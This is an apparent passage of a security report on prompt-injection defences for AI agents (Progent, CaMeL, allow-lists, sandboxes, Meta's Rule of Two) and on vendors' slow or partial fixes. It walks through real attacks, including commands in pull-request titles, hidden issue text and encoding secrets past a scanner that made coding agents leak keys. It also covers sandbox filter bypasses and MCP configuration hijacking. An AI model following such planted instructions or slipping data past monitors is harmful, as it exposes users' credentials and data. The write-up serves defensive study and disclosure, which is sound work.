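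| Area | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under adaptive attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 19.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 25.8% |

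Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. But the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack, since the researchers suspect that disguising the instruction to fool the rule writer also made the agent less likely to follow it. In banking, the adaptive attack did slightly better, by a little more than the variation between runs. The office tasks don't show whether Progent improves security, because the small model ignored the planted instructions even without a defence.

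With Progent, the agent completed about 26% of its tasks under the adaptive attack, compared with 45% with no defence, and needed roughly 15 times as many model calls per task. Its completion rate barely fell on banking tasks, perhaps because they are more predictable. Since the weak model also wrote the rules, a better model might write rules that block less legitimate work.

Narisetty and colleagues didn't test attacks that a computer optimises using the model's internals, or attacks that stay within the permitted tools, such as changing the account number on a payment the user asked for. They also didn't test stronger models or any other defence that works outside the model. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and the researchers work for a company that is building a product on this approach. They acknowledge these gaps and say only that the result is consistent with fixed rules being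 harder to beat than filters.

### Allow-lists for destinations

A monitor that reads outgoing data has to recognise the secret in whatever form it leaves. Rahman and Kim tested this with an agent that was allowed to send its secret to only one trusted host, and a guard that searched requests to other hosts for the secret's exact text. When planted pages asked for the secret in altered forms, 50.0% of attempts succeeded with the guard and 56.7% without it. They then improved the guard to undo the encodings they had used, and it stopped all of them, but a simple letter-substitution cipher they had left out got past it every time.

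A destination allow-list avoids the problem because it checks only where a request is going. The software refuses any request to a host that isn't on the list, so encoding the secret or splitting it between several requests makes no difference. The table compares how this and the other defences performed against pages that presented the leak as a routine part of the task.

| Defence | Model | Share of reworded attacks that leaked the secret |
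|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidentiality instruction | GPT-4o | 31.9% |
| Instruction forbidding disclosure "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0% |
| Instruction listing forbidden behaviours, without that phrase | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
| No special defence | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% |
| Web page in a separate, labelled input | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |
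| Allow-list of destinations | Any | 0% by definition |

The allow-list's 0% is essentially true by definition, because Rahman and Kim count a leak as the secret reaching an untrusted host, which the allow-list forbids. The order of the 21.2%, 38.8% and 32.5% results may mean little, because each comes from a single run, and two runs of an identical set-up with GPT-4o gave 31.9% and 40.0%. The broad instruction did as well as the structural defences only when it included the words "in any form".

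An allow-list can still let data out through the destinations it permits. EchoLeak's data left through a permitted Microsoft service that fetched material from elsewhere, so an administrator has to check what each listed service will pass on, as well as who owns it. A payroll agent that deals with a bank and a tax office can manage with a short list, but an agent that researches suppliers on the open web can't. Rahman and Kim didn't measure how many real tasks fall into each group. For open destinations, they suggest labelling a secret when it enters the agent's context and refusing any output derived from it, similar to the labelling defence Das and colleagues tried on memory. A company can't add this labelling to a product whose internals it can't access.

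### Sandboxes with restricted networks

A sandbox limits which files a program run by the agent can open and which network addresses it can reach. The operating system or a container enforces these limits, rather than the agent's own software. Because the limits cover the whole process, the agent can't get round them by switching from the file tool to the shell.

OpenAI describes a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. A file there contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. Package and repository rules block both changes, network restrictions prevent the code from being sent out, and the agent's credentials let it propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste the developer's time or propose something harmful, but a person has to accept the change before it reaches the live product.

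The restrictions get in the way when a task needs the network, for instance to install a package that isn't yet approved or to test against a live service. A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. Anything inside can usually reach everything else there, including any credentials the administrator has put in. Li and colleagues found that the sub-agents of the coding agents they tested inherit the permissions of the agent that starts them, so delegating a task doesn't narrow its access.

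Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, measured how much a hardened platform helps. They ran 406 attack tasks in replicas of OpenClaw and two related platforms. Attacks against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 70% of cases on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw, a version with added security. The rate fell partly because SeClaw had dropped features such as a way for add-ons to load their own plugins. Attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 22% of cases on every platform. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw against two of the four kinds of attack.

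Malicious plugins succeeded every time on every platform that hadn't been hardened against them, whichever model the agent used. Plugins run inside the agent's own process with the agent's privileges, so the model has no opportunity to refuse. Leaving out the plugin loader stopped these attacks but also removed support for plugins. That is probably the right trade-off for many companies, though some users chose OpenClaw because it is easy to extend.

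### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison proposed splitting an agent into a part that can act and a part that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, develops the idea. Suppose a user asks the agent to send her colleague Dana the invoice that came from a printing firm this morning.

1. A planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program that finds the firm's message, extracts the invoice, looks up Dana's address in the contacts and sends the invoice to her.
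2. Ordinary code runs the program. When a step needs someone to interpret a message, the code passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the information requested.
3. The code tags every value with its source and with who may see it. Before each tool call it checks the tags against a policy, and it refuses the call or asks the user if they don't match.

If the firm's email contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts to a stranger, the instruction reaches the reading model but not the planner. The reading model can't call tools, and the program has no forwarding step, so the worst the reading model can do is return the wrong invoice. If the user had asked the agent to send the invoice to an address mentioned in the email, the tag would show that the address came from outside, and the code could block the call. CaMeL therefore gives some protection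 against data-flow attacks as well as control-flow ones.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it defends against succeeded. With CaMeL, the models read 2.82 times as much text and wrote 2.73 times as much. Like Progent's original results, these come from a fixed set of attacks.

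Rahman and Kim built a simpler version without the tags. They gave the secret only to the planner and the page only to the reader. Nothing leaked in 80 runs of the reworded attacks. As with the allow-list, this result follows largely from the design, because the reader can't leak a secret it doesn't have. Rahman and Kim report one slip in 100 by the planner, although they count no leaks elsewhere. The agent summarised ordinary pages acceptably nine times out of ten, but summarising is the easy case because the steps are the same whatever the page contains.

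The separation fails when outside text is supposed to decide what happens next. When a user asks her agent to add an email to her calendar if it is a meeting request, the email has to influence what the agent does. CaMeL handles this by asking the user, which brings back the approval prompts that people stop reading. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for defences outside the model. Tasks of this kind are often the ones people most want to hand over.

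CaMeL doesn't try to protect text that a person will read, so planted instructions can still distort a summary. It can also leak private data without breaking any rule, for example through errors that an attacker triggers. An observer who can tell whether an error occurred learns something about the data that caused it, much as Paul learned a name from the links that Claude chose. CaMeL's planner also treats everything in the user's request as hers, including any attacker's text she pastes into it.

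### Meta's Rule of Two

Companies rarely apply these limits singly, and they need some way to decide which powers an agent can safely hold together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, within a session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

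An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but widens its last condition to include changing state, such as paying an invoice or deleting a record. It therefore covers an agent that pays a convincing fake invoice, which doesn't require sending data anywhere.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. With only B and C, the assistant processes mail only from trusted senders, so a stranger's instructions never reach it. With only A and C, it has no access to private data, which suits a test environment but not a real mailbox. With only A and B, it reads all mail but can send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

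Meta's rule lets an agent change configuration partway through a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But the rule's reliance on sessions is a weakness when an assistant has long-term memory. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start, but Das and colleagues planted an instruction in one session and used it in another. A developer who follows the rule would have to treat saved memories as untrustworthy input too.

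Meta notes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if the user approves a warning without reading it. It also admits that some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as background work where asking a person is impractical.

### Each limit on the mail assistant

The employee's mail assistant met all three of Willison's conditions and also has all three of Meta's properties. The limits in the table are fairly tight.

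| Limit | Setting | Attack it stops | Attack that still works | Task it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower retrieval | Opens only the conversation it is answering | A stranger's email asks for an old contract in the reply | The sender asks for something earlier in the same conversation | Finding what she agreed with a supplier last year |
| Rules at each tool call | May sort mail, save drafts and reply to a sender, but not forward or attach | Planted text makes it forward the contract | Planted text makes it copy part of the contract into a reply | Sending a customer a brochure she asked for |
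| Allow-list of recipients | Sends only to people the employee has written to before | A stranger asks for data and waits for the reply | An attacker writes from a regular contact's hijacked account | The first answer to a new customer |
| Sandbox | Opens attachments in a container with no network access | A program in an attachment tries to steal files from her laptop | Planted text misuses the mail tools, which have to work outside the container | Opening a document that loads its contents from the internet |
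| Planner and reader | Her request alone fixes the steps, and a model without tools reads the mail | Planted text adds a step, such as forwarding | Planted text distorts a summary or a draft | "Do whatever Priya's email asks" |

Narrow retrieval, tool-call rules and a list of recipients would each have stopped the assistant from sending the contract to a stranger at two in the morning. Together, they also cover some of each other's gaps. For example, an attacker using a hijacked contact's account could get past the recipient list, but narrow retrieval would withhold the contract unless it was part of that conversation.

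The limits have to apply to the assistant's credentials as well as its software. A thief who copies the token can call the mail server directly, bypassing any rules inside the assistant. If the mail server blocks messages to unlisted recipients sent with that token, the same limit applies to the thief. OpenAI similarly recommends placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. But the consent screen the employee used offered only "read mail" and "send mail", so the narrower settings would depend on the mail provider supporting them.

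A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant reply on its own to known people, within the existing conversation and without attachments, and save everything else as a draft. The employee would approve a few drafts each morning, and she could judge them better than a stream of one-line prompts because she would see the text and the recipient. New customers would have to wait until she woke up, which could be a problem for a sales team that might have bought the assistant to answer them.

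### What official guidance recommends

The six agencies' guidance, which CISA announced on 1 May 2026, recommends most of the limits above, including an approved list of tools and tool versions, separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, and networks divided so that one compromised agent can't reach the others. It also recommends that agents have no way to change their own privileges or write to their logs, and that by default they stop and pass the decision to a person when a situation is unclear.

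The agencies go further than any of the companies. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in August, after an incident in which it saw signs of an agent pursuing a goal in ways its user hadn't intended.

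The AWS and SANS specialists instead wrote for companies that already have agents running or in development. Rittenhouse, one of the AWS specialists, presents their advice as an extension of security practices that companies already trust. They recommend keeping backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them. They also recommend letting low-impact actions run unattended when the system's confidence is high, but sending high-impact actions to a person regardless of confidence.

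To prepare for failure, they also call for software to suspend an agent that crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person. Containment should then, at the same time, cancel credentials and sessions, cut outgoing traffic, disable tools, and restrict data access while increasing logging. OpenAI explains that cancelling credentials and stopping the agent are separate jobs, because a cancelled credential doesn't halt work already under way, and stopping a task doesn't cancel tokens the agent has already obtained.

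Monitoring takes longer to set up. AWS and SANS advise recording at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour, starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents are running while the data is collected, so the company depends on its tool-call rules until the detection rules are tuned.

AWS and OpenAI sell services for running agents, so they have reason to advise customers on controls rather than tell them to wait. The agencies have no such interest, but they also aren't affected when work goes undone. Taken literally, their advice rules out the mail assistant, because most people's mailboxes contain sensitive information. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simpler ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping the ones that aren't worth doing. For the sorting half of the assistant's job, a mailbox rule that files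 messages by sender would often be enough, and it can't follow an instruction in an email.

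## Why vendor fixes arrive late or cover only part of the problem

Vendors write the software around their models, so they could build in many of these limits from the start. Instead, they often add a limit only after a researcher reports a flaw, and customers may stay exposed for months afterward.

### From the report to the customer

A researcher usually reports a flaw privately through the vendor's bug bounty programme, which pays for such reports. The vendor's staff try to reproduce the attack, decide how serious it is, and then write a fix. All customers get the fix at once if the product runs on the vendor's servers, but customers who run the software themselves have to install it. They usually find out about it from an advisory or a scanner. The scanner checks their software against the CVE catalogue, the public list of known flaws, so it can't flag a flaw that isn't listed there.

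| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Made public | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 | Yes |
| BodySnatcher, ServiceNow | October 2025 | Within a week | January 2026 | Yes |
| Rogue Agent, Google Dialogflow CX | November 2025 | June 2026, after a first fix in April | After the June fix | No |
| Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic | October 2025 | In part | April 2026 | No |
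| Gemini CLI Action, Google | By April 2026 | In part | April 2026 | No |
| Copilot Agent, GitHub | By March 2026 | Not in full by April 2026 | April 2026 | No |
| Claude Code sandbox, setting to block all traffic | By November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | Through the CVE entry | Yes, but for a library |
| Claude Code sandbox, address filter | 3 April 2026 | 31 March 2026 | After mid-April 2026 | No |

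The table covers only flaws that became public, so it can't show a typical repair time. Google probably took seven months, compared with ServiceNow's week, because it had the bigger job of changing an environment that many chatbots shared.

The two sandbox flaws show that a vendor can fix a problem quickly and still leave customers uninformed. Claude Code's sandbox sends outgoing traffic through a filter that blocks unapproved destinations. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the filter at first treated a setting meant to block all traffic as permission to allow all of it. Anthropic fixed this 37 days after the sandbox's general release, but the CVE named a software library inside Claude Code that most users have never heard of. Teams using that setting had no warning that the filter had been letting all traffic through.

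In the second flaw, the filter and the operating system interpreted the same address differently, so the filter approved one destination and the computer connected to another. Anthropic says it had found the flaw and shipped a fix three days before Aonan Guan, a security engineer, reported it. The flaw had been in the product for more than five months by then. Anthropic issued no CVE and left the problem out of its release notes, so users of older versions had no particular reason to update.

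### Three agents on GitHub

Guan had already reported a more serious problem to Anthropic in October 2025. GitHub Actions runs a software project's automated jobs, for example when somebody proposes a code change. Some projects give these jobs to AI agents, which then read text from strangers on a machine that also holds the project's secret keys. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how Guan took keys from three such agents with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, two researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

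Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes for vulnerabilities. It copied each change's title directly into the model's prompt and gave the agent a shell and access to every secret on the machine. When Guan put a command in a title, the agent ran it and listed the project's keys as a security finding, which the tool posted as a public comment.

Google's Gemini CLI Action works on issues, the reports people file about a project. Guan added a passage disguised as trusted content to an issue, and the agent published its own API key in a comment.

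GitHub had protected its Copilot Agent better. It removed secrets from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned the agent's work for anything that looked like a key, and used a firewall to restrict its network connections to approved sites. Guan hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a developer who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only a harmless request. The agent found the secrets in other programs on the same machine, where GitHub had not removed them. It encoded them, so the scanner missed them, and included them in a proposed change. The firewall let this through because the agent has to send its finished work to GitHub, where the attacker could read it.

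In all three cases, the software treated a stranger's text as part of the task and gave the agent access to credentials. A reviewing agent doesn't need a general-purpose shell, and removing it would have stopped the first attack whatever the title said. GitHub limits the exposure somewhat. By default, it withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, so the attack on Anthropic's tool threatens projects that have overridden this default. Guan writes that such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many.

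The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could also take GitHub tokens. When he confirmed it could, Anthropic raised the attack's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It then blocked the one command his demonstration had used and added security advice to the tool's documentation. Guan says another command would reveal the same information, although he told SecurityWeek he hadn't attempted a full attack on the changed version.

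Google paid $1,337 and added further instructions to the agent's system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The agent kept the same tools, so its protection still depended on the model following the right instructions.

GitHub first closed the report, calling it a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from GitHub's own code that its protections were supposed to prevent this, and GitHub reopened the case. In March 2026 it paid him $500 and described the problem as an "architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict.

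None of the three companies issued a CVE or an advisory. This matters most to teams that pin a tool to one version, a sensible precaution against hostile updates. In March 2026, somebody published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach models, on a public package index. It was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Pinning protects a team from such a release, but it also keeps the team on a vulnerable version until somebody tells it to upgrade.

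Anthropic explained that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". On that view, running the tool on strangers' proposals is misuse, and vendors don't normally issue CVEs for misuse. But Anthropic also rated the flaw critical and changed the code, as a vendor would for a defect. Even if it was misuse, the users needed to be told, and few of them would have reread the documentation.

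### Private reports and public warnings

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, thinks vendors are wrong to ask for private reports of every successful prompt injection. He argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that private reporting makes sense when it gives a vendor time to fix something. Blocking one malicious prompt fixes little, because researchers often find another the same day. When the vendor announces a fix, customers conclude that the danger has passed.

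Bargury thinks vendors choose how exposed an agent is by design, accepting some risk in return for a more capable product. Customers can't judge that choice without seeing what goes wrong. He would treat injections like malware, where researchers publish identifying details of new samples at once, and teaching antivirus software to recognise one more sample isn't considered a fix for Windows.

He makes an exception for an agent's architecture, since a vendor can make a risky choice without realising it. Most of the flaws in the table fall under that exception because vendors could repair their causes, such as ServiceNow's shared secret. Publishing EchoLeak in January 2025 would have exposed customers who had no setting that would protect them.

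The malware comparison is also weak because a company can load a published malware signature into its own antivirus software, but a customer can't add a filter inside an assistant that Microsoft or OpenAI runs. An attacker, however, can immediately reuse a published prompt against many copies of the same model. Bargury's case is stronger on what should happen after the fix. Traditionally, a public notice is supposed to follow a private report, but for the three GitHub agents there was only the private report. A useful notice would list the vulnerable versions, what the agent reads and which secrets it can reach, because the last two remain true after the vendor has blocked a particular prompt.

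### The dispute over MCP's design

Guan's findings concerned individual products. In spring 2026, researchers and Anthropic disagreed about who should fix a mistake that many products share.

An agent can connect to an MCP server over the network or start one as a program on its own computer. The second method, called STDIO, uses a configuration entry that contains the command to start the server, and MCP's official software kits run whatever command is in that entry. This is safe if only the computer's owner can write the entry. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes products that let outsiders influence the entry, in some cases through a web interface that required no login, so that they could run any command on the machine.

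*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, explains that hidden instructions on a web page could lead the assistant in the coding editor Windsurf to change the configuration, and that Windsurf ran the new command without asking the user. OX found that other editors, including Cursor and Claude Code, were also vulnerable but needed some action from the user.

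OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to solve the problem in the official kits. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists its four proposals:

- Start servers only from a fixed manifest, instead of from any command.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before they build commands from changeable input.
- Require MCP marketplaces to list only servers with a manifest signed by a verified developer.

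The last proposal followed a test in which OX got a malicious trial server into nine of eleven marketplaces.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". OX says Anthropic regards STDIO as a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking their inputs. But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has put on record, and that the rest is OX's paraphrase. LangChain and Microsoft also told OX that the behaviour was by design. According to bdtechtalks, the vendors' main argument is flexibility, because a universal standard can't restrict much of what developers build with it.

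Another security company, ARMO, has defended the design in more detail. According to patchdayalert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argues that OX blames the protocol for what an operating system normally does when asked to start a program. In ARMO's view, using STDIO is no more dangerous than installing a package from a public index, so teams should vet MCP servers as carefully as they vet packages.

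Vetting the server doesn't help when an outsider can replace the command that starts it, as OX complained. ARMO is right that software for starting programs has to start them, but the proposed dangerous mode would still let developers do what they do now, as long as they chose it deliberately. OX lists ten affected products, and since their makers can all make much the same mistake, a warning in the kit seems worthwhile.

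OX overstates its remedy when it claims that a root patch would have protected millions of users instantly, because each product would first have had to adopt the new version of the kit. Blocking risky programs can also fail. One of the ten flaws on OX's list is a way around a command allow-list, and Help Net Security describes another bypass in Cursor, where approved commands could be made to run the attackers' code. OX's figure of 150 million downloads of the affected packages is plausible but unverified, according to patchdayalert, and automated systems inflate such counts.

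### One route closed at a time

Narrow patches appeal to vendors because engineers know exactly which route the researcher used, can test that they have closed it, and are unlikely to break anything else. The next researcher then looks for a similar route. Anthropic repeatedly restricted its Chrome extension without checking whether clicks came from a person, and Microsoft's Word assistant was still vulnerable 144 days after the first warning. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

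Writing for Google, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". That is a fair description of models' tendency to follow instructions in the wrong text, and adaptive attacks on published defences support it. But a vendor can keep a project's keys where a hijacked agent can't read them, and the difficulty of preventing injection doesn't excuse failing to do so.

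At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security company Novee showed that one malicious GitHub issue could compromise agents running in their default set-ups in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own GitHub projects. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that Google rated its flaw 10.0, the maximum severity. Google then changed which material Gemini CLI trusts when no person is present, even though this broke existing set-ups. Anthropic released several patches before assigning a CVE. Both responses were better than those Guan had received, but the general pattern he described still worked on the vendors' own projects.

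### Who has to make the repair

The model's developer, the protocol's maintainers, the maker of the product built on both, and the customer who sets it up share responsibility for an agent's security. OX made more than 30 separate reports to the makers of affected MCP products. Of the ten flaws on its list, three had patches when OX published. Six of the others had only been reported to the maker, and one had only a warning to users. A change to the official MCP kits would have reduced the work of reporting and patching each product, even if some remained, so there is fairly good evidence that divided responsibility slows repairs.

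Customers who copy a vendor's insecure setup also may not get the vendor's fix. Novee found that OpenAI's Codex could pass an attacker's instructions from one stage of a job to the next through a file the agent could edit. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented the file as untrusted. Other projects that had copied the setup had to notice the new documentation and do the same.

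### The cost of restrictions and the speed of releases

The test of Progent showed that stricter limits make agents less useful, which affects what vendors ship. Vendors defend MCP's flexibility partly for commercial reasons, since developers would be less likely to adopt a standard that blocked what they wanted to build. According to clawdbytes (2026), a machine-written digest, Claude Code stopped enforcing its "deny" rules on commands with more than 50 parts because Anthropic's engineers preferred speed. That motive is unconfirmed, but long commands are slow to check and users notice delays.

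Vendors also consider how likely anyone is to use a flaw when deciding whether to fix it. In July 2026, researchers at Pillar escaped the sandboxes of four coding agents. Most of the flaws now have fixes, but Google left two in its Antigravity editor unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The attacks require a developer to trust a poisoned project. Pillar replies that developers open unfamiliar projects every day, which is hard to dispute.

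Agents have spread faster than anyone can review them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, tracks 53 agent projects, and seven of them release updates at least daily. The fastest averaged one every eight hours, and Help Net Security notes that the usual scanning tools weren't built for that pace. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by the investment firm Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

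Fast releases also help, because a vendor that ships every day can ship a fix the same day. The delay comes from finding the flaw among the changes or persuading users to update. Counts of published advisories are a poor measure of how well a project handles security flaws, because a project that never publishes an advisory has a count of zero however many flaws it contains. In OWASP's survey, Claude Code had 22 advisories and the workflow platform n8n had 57.

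### Monitoring built for people

Some security specialists blame monitoring that expects human behaviour. An agent works at all hours and makes thousands of requests, so alarms designed for employees may sound constantly or not at all. Guan's attack on Copilot partly fits this account, because the keys were sent out in a proposed code change, which is what a coding agent normally produces.

Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) describes a case in which one query through an approved ChatGPT connection retrieved over 400 sensitive files in under a second, with no warning. A monitor tuned to human speed should have raised an alarm, because nobody opens 400 files in a second. More likely, nothing was monitoring that connection, or the monitor counted the query as one event. Of all the proposed causes, monitoring tuned to human speed has the least direct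 evidence.

### What criminals have done with injection

Researchers reported nearly all the injection flaws described so far. If criminals rarely use them, a slow fix does less damage than the dates suggest. Three counts from 2026 give some idea of how often they do.

| Count | What it covers | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Planted instructions on public web pages | Malicious ones rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 | Email, most social media and unusual wording |
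| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | About 1.2 billion web pages, plus results from two search engines for internet-connected servers | 15,387 verified injections on 11,722 pages | Email and injections without a known indicator phrase |
| Check Point | Prompts that the company observed | Longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of prompts | Activity outside the prompts it observes |

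Google searched a public archive of the web for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. Many were pranks, attempts to promote a business or instructions telling AI agents to stay away. Google found only a few that tried to steal data, and they were crude. It saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

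*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found verified injections on 9,676 pages in the web archive, or about one in every 124,000 pages examined. These pages came from only 285 hosts, and the 12,075 injections on them used 283 templates, so a small number of people or tools probably produced most of the injections.

Check Point's figures sound more alarming, partly because of how the company presents them. Its summary says that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months. But Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that longer malicious texts rose fivefold, and that such texts are more typical of attacks through outside content. Some of them may have been direct attacks that users typed in themselves. Check Point also sells protection against these attacks.

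Some of the injections are real attempts at fraud rather than pranks. The security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects that attackers are using organised tools. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way.

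Established companies have planted instructions too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent visiting AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions, to combat abuse of its services. In December 2026, the company said it would stop.

Counts of public web pages give little information about attacks by email, the route used in EchoLeak and many other demonstrations. A successful theft may also leave no sign that the victim would recognise. The low numbers are therefore good evidence that crude injection isn't yet widespread on the web, but much weaker evidence that targeted attacks on companies are rare.

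Criminals have already done serious damage around agents by other means, as in the Drift theft. In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware infected software packages and used configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor to keep running. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the first wave reached more than 170 packages and that thieves took a limited set of credentials from two OpenAI employees' devices. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware there. The malware stole credentials when somebody opened the code in an AI coding tool, so the hackers didn't need to manipulate a model.

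Vendor defences therefore lag most clearly against stolen credentials and hostile packages, where criminals are already ahead of vendors. For injection, vendors are behind researchers but have often fixed flaws before any known criminal use. ServiceNow knew of no victims when it fixed BodySnatcher, and Microsoft knew of none when it fixed EchoLeak. The newest models also resist old attacks much better than models released a few months earlier, which protects customers who never read security advisories.

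Google expects injection attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers are using AI to cut their own costs. Better token protection could also encourage these attacks, since a thief who can no longer use a copied token from his own computer has more reason to attack the agent that holds it.
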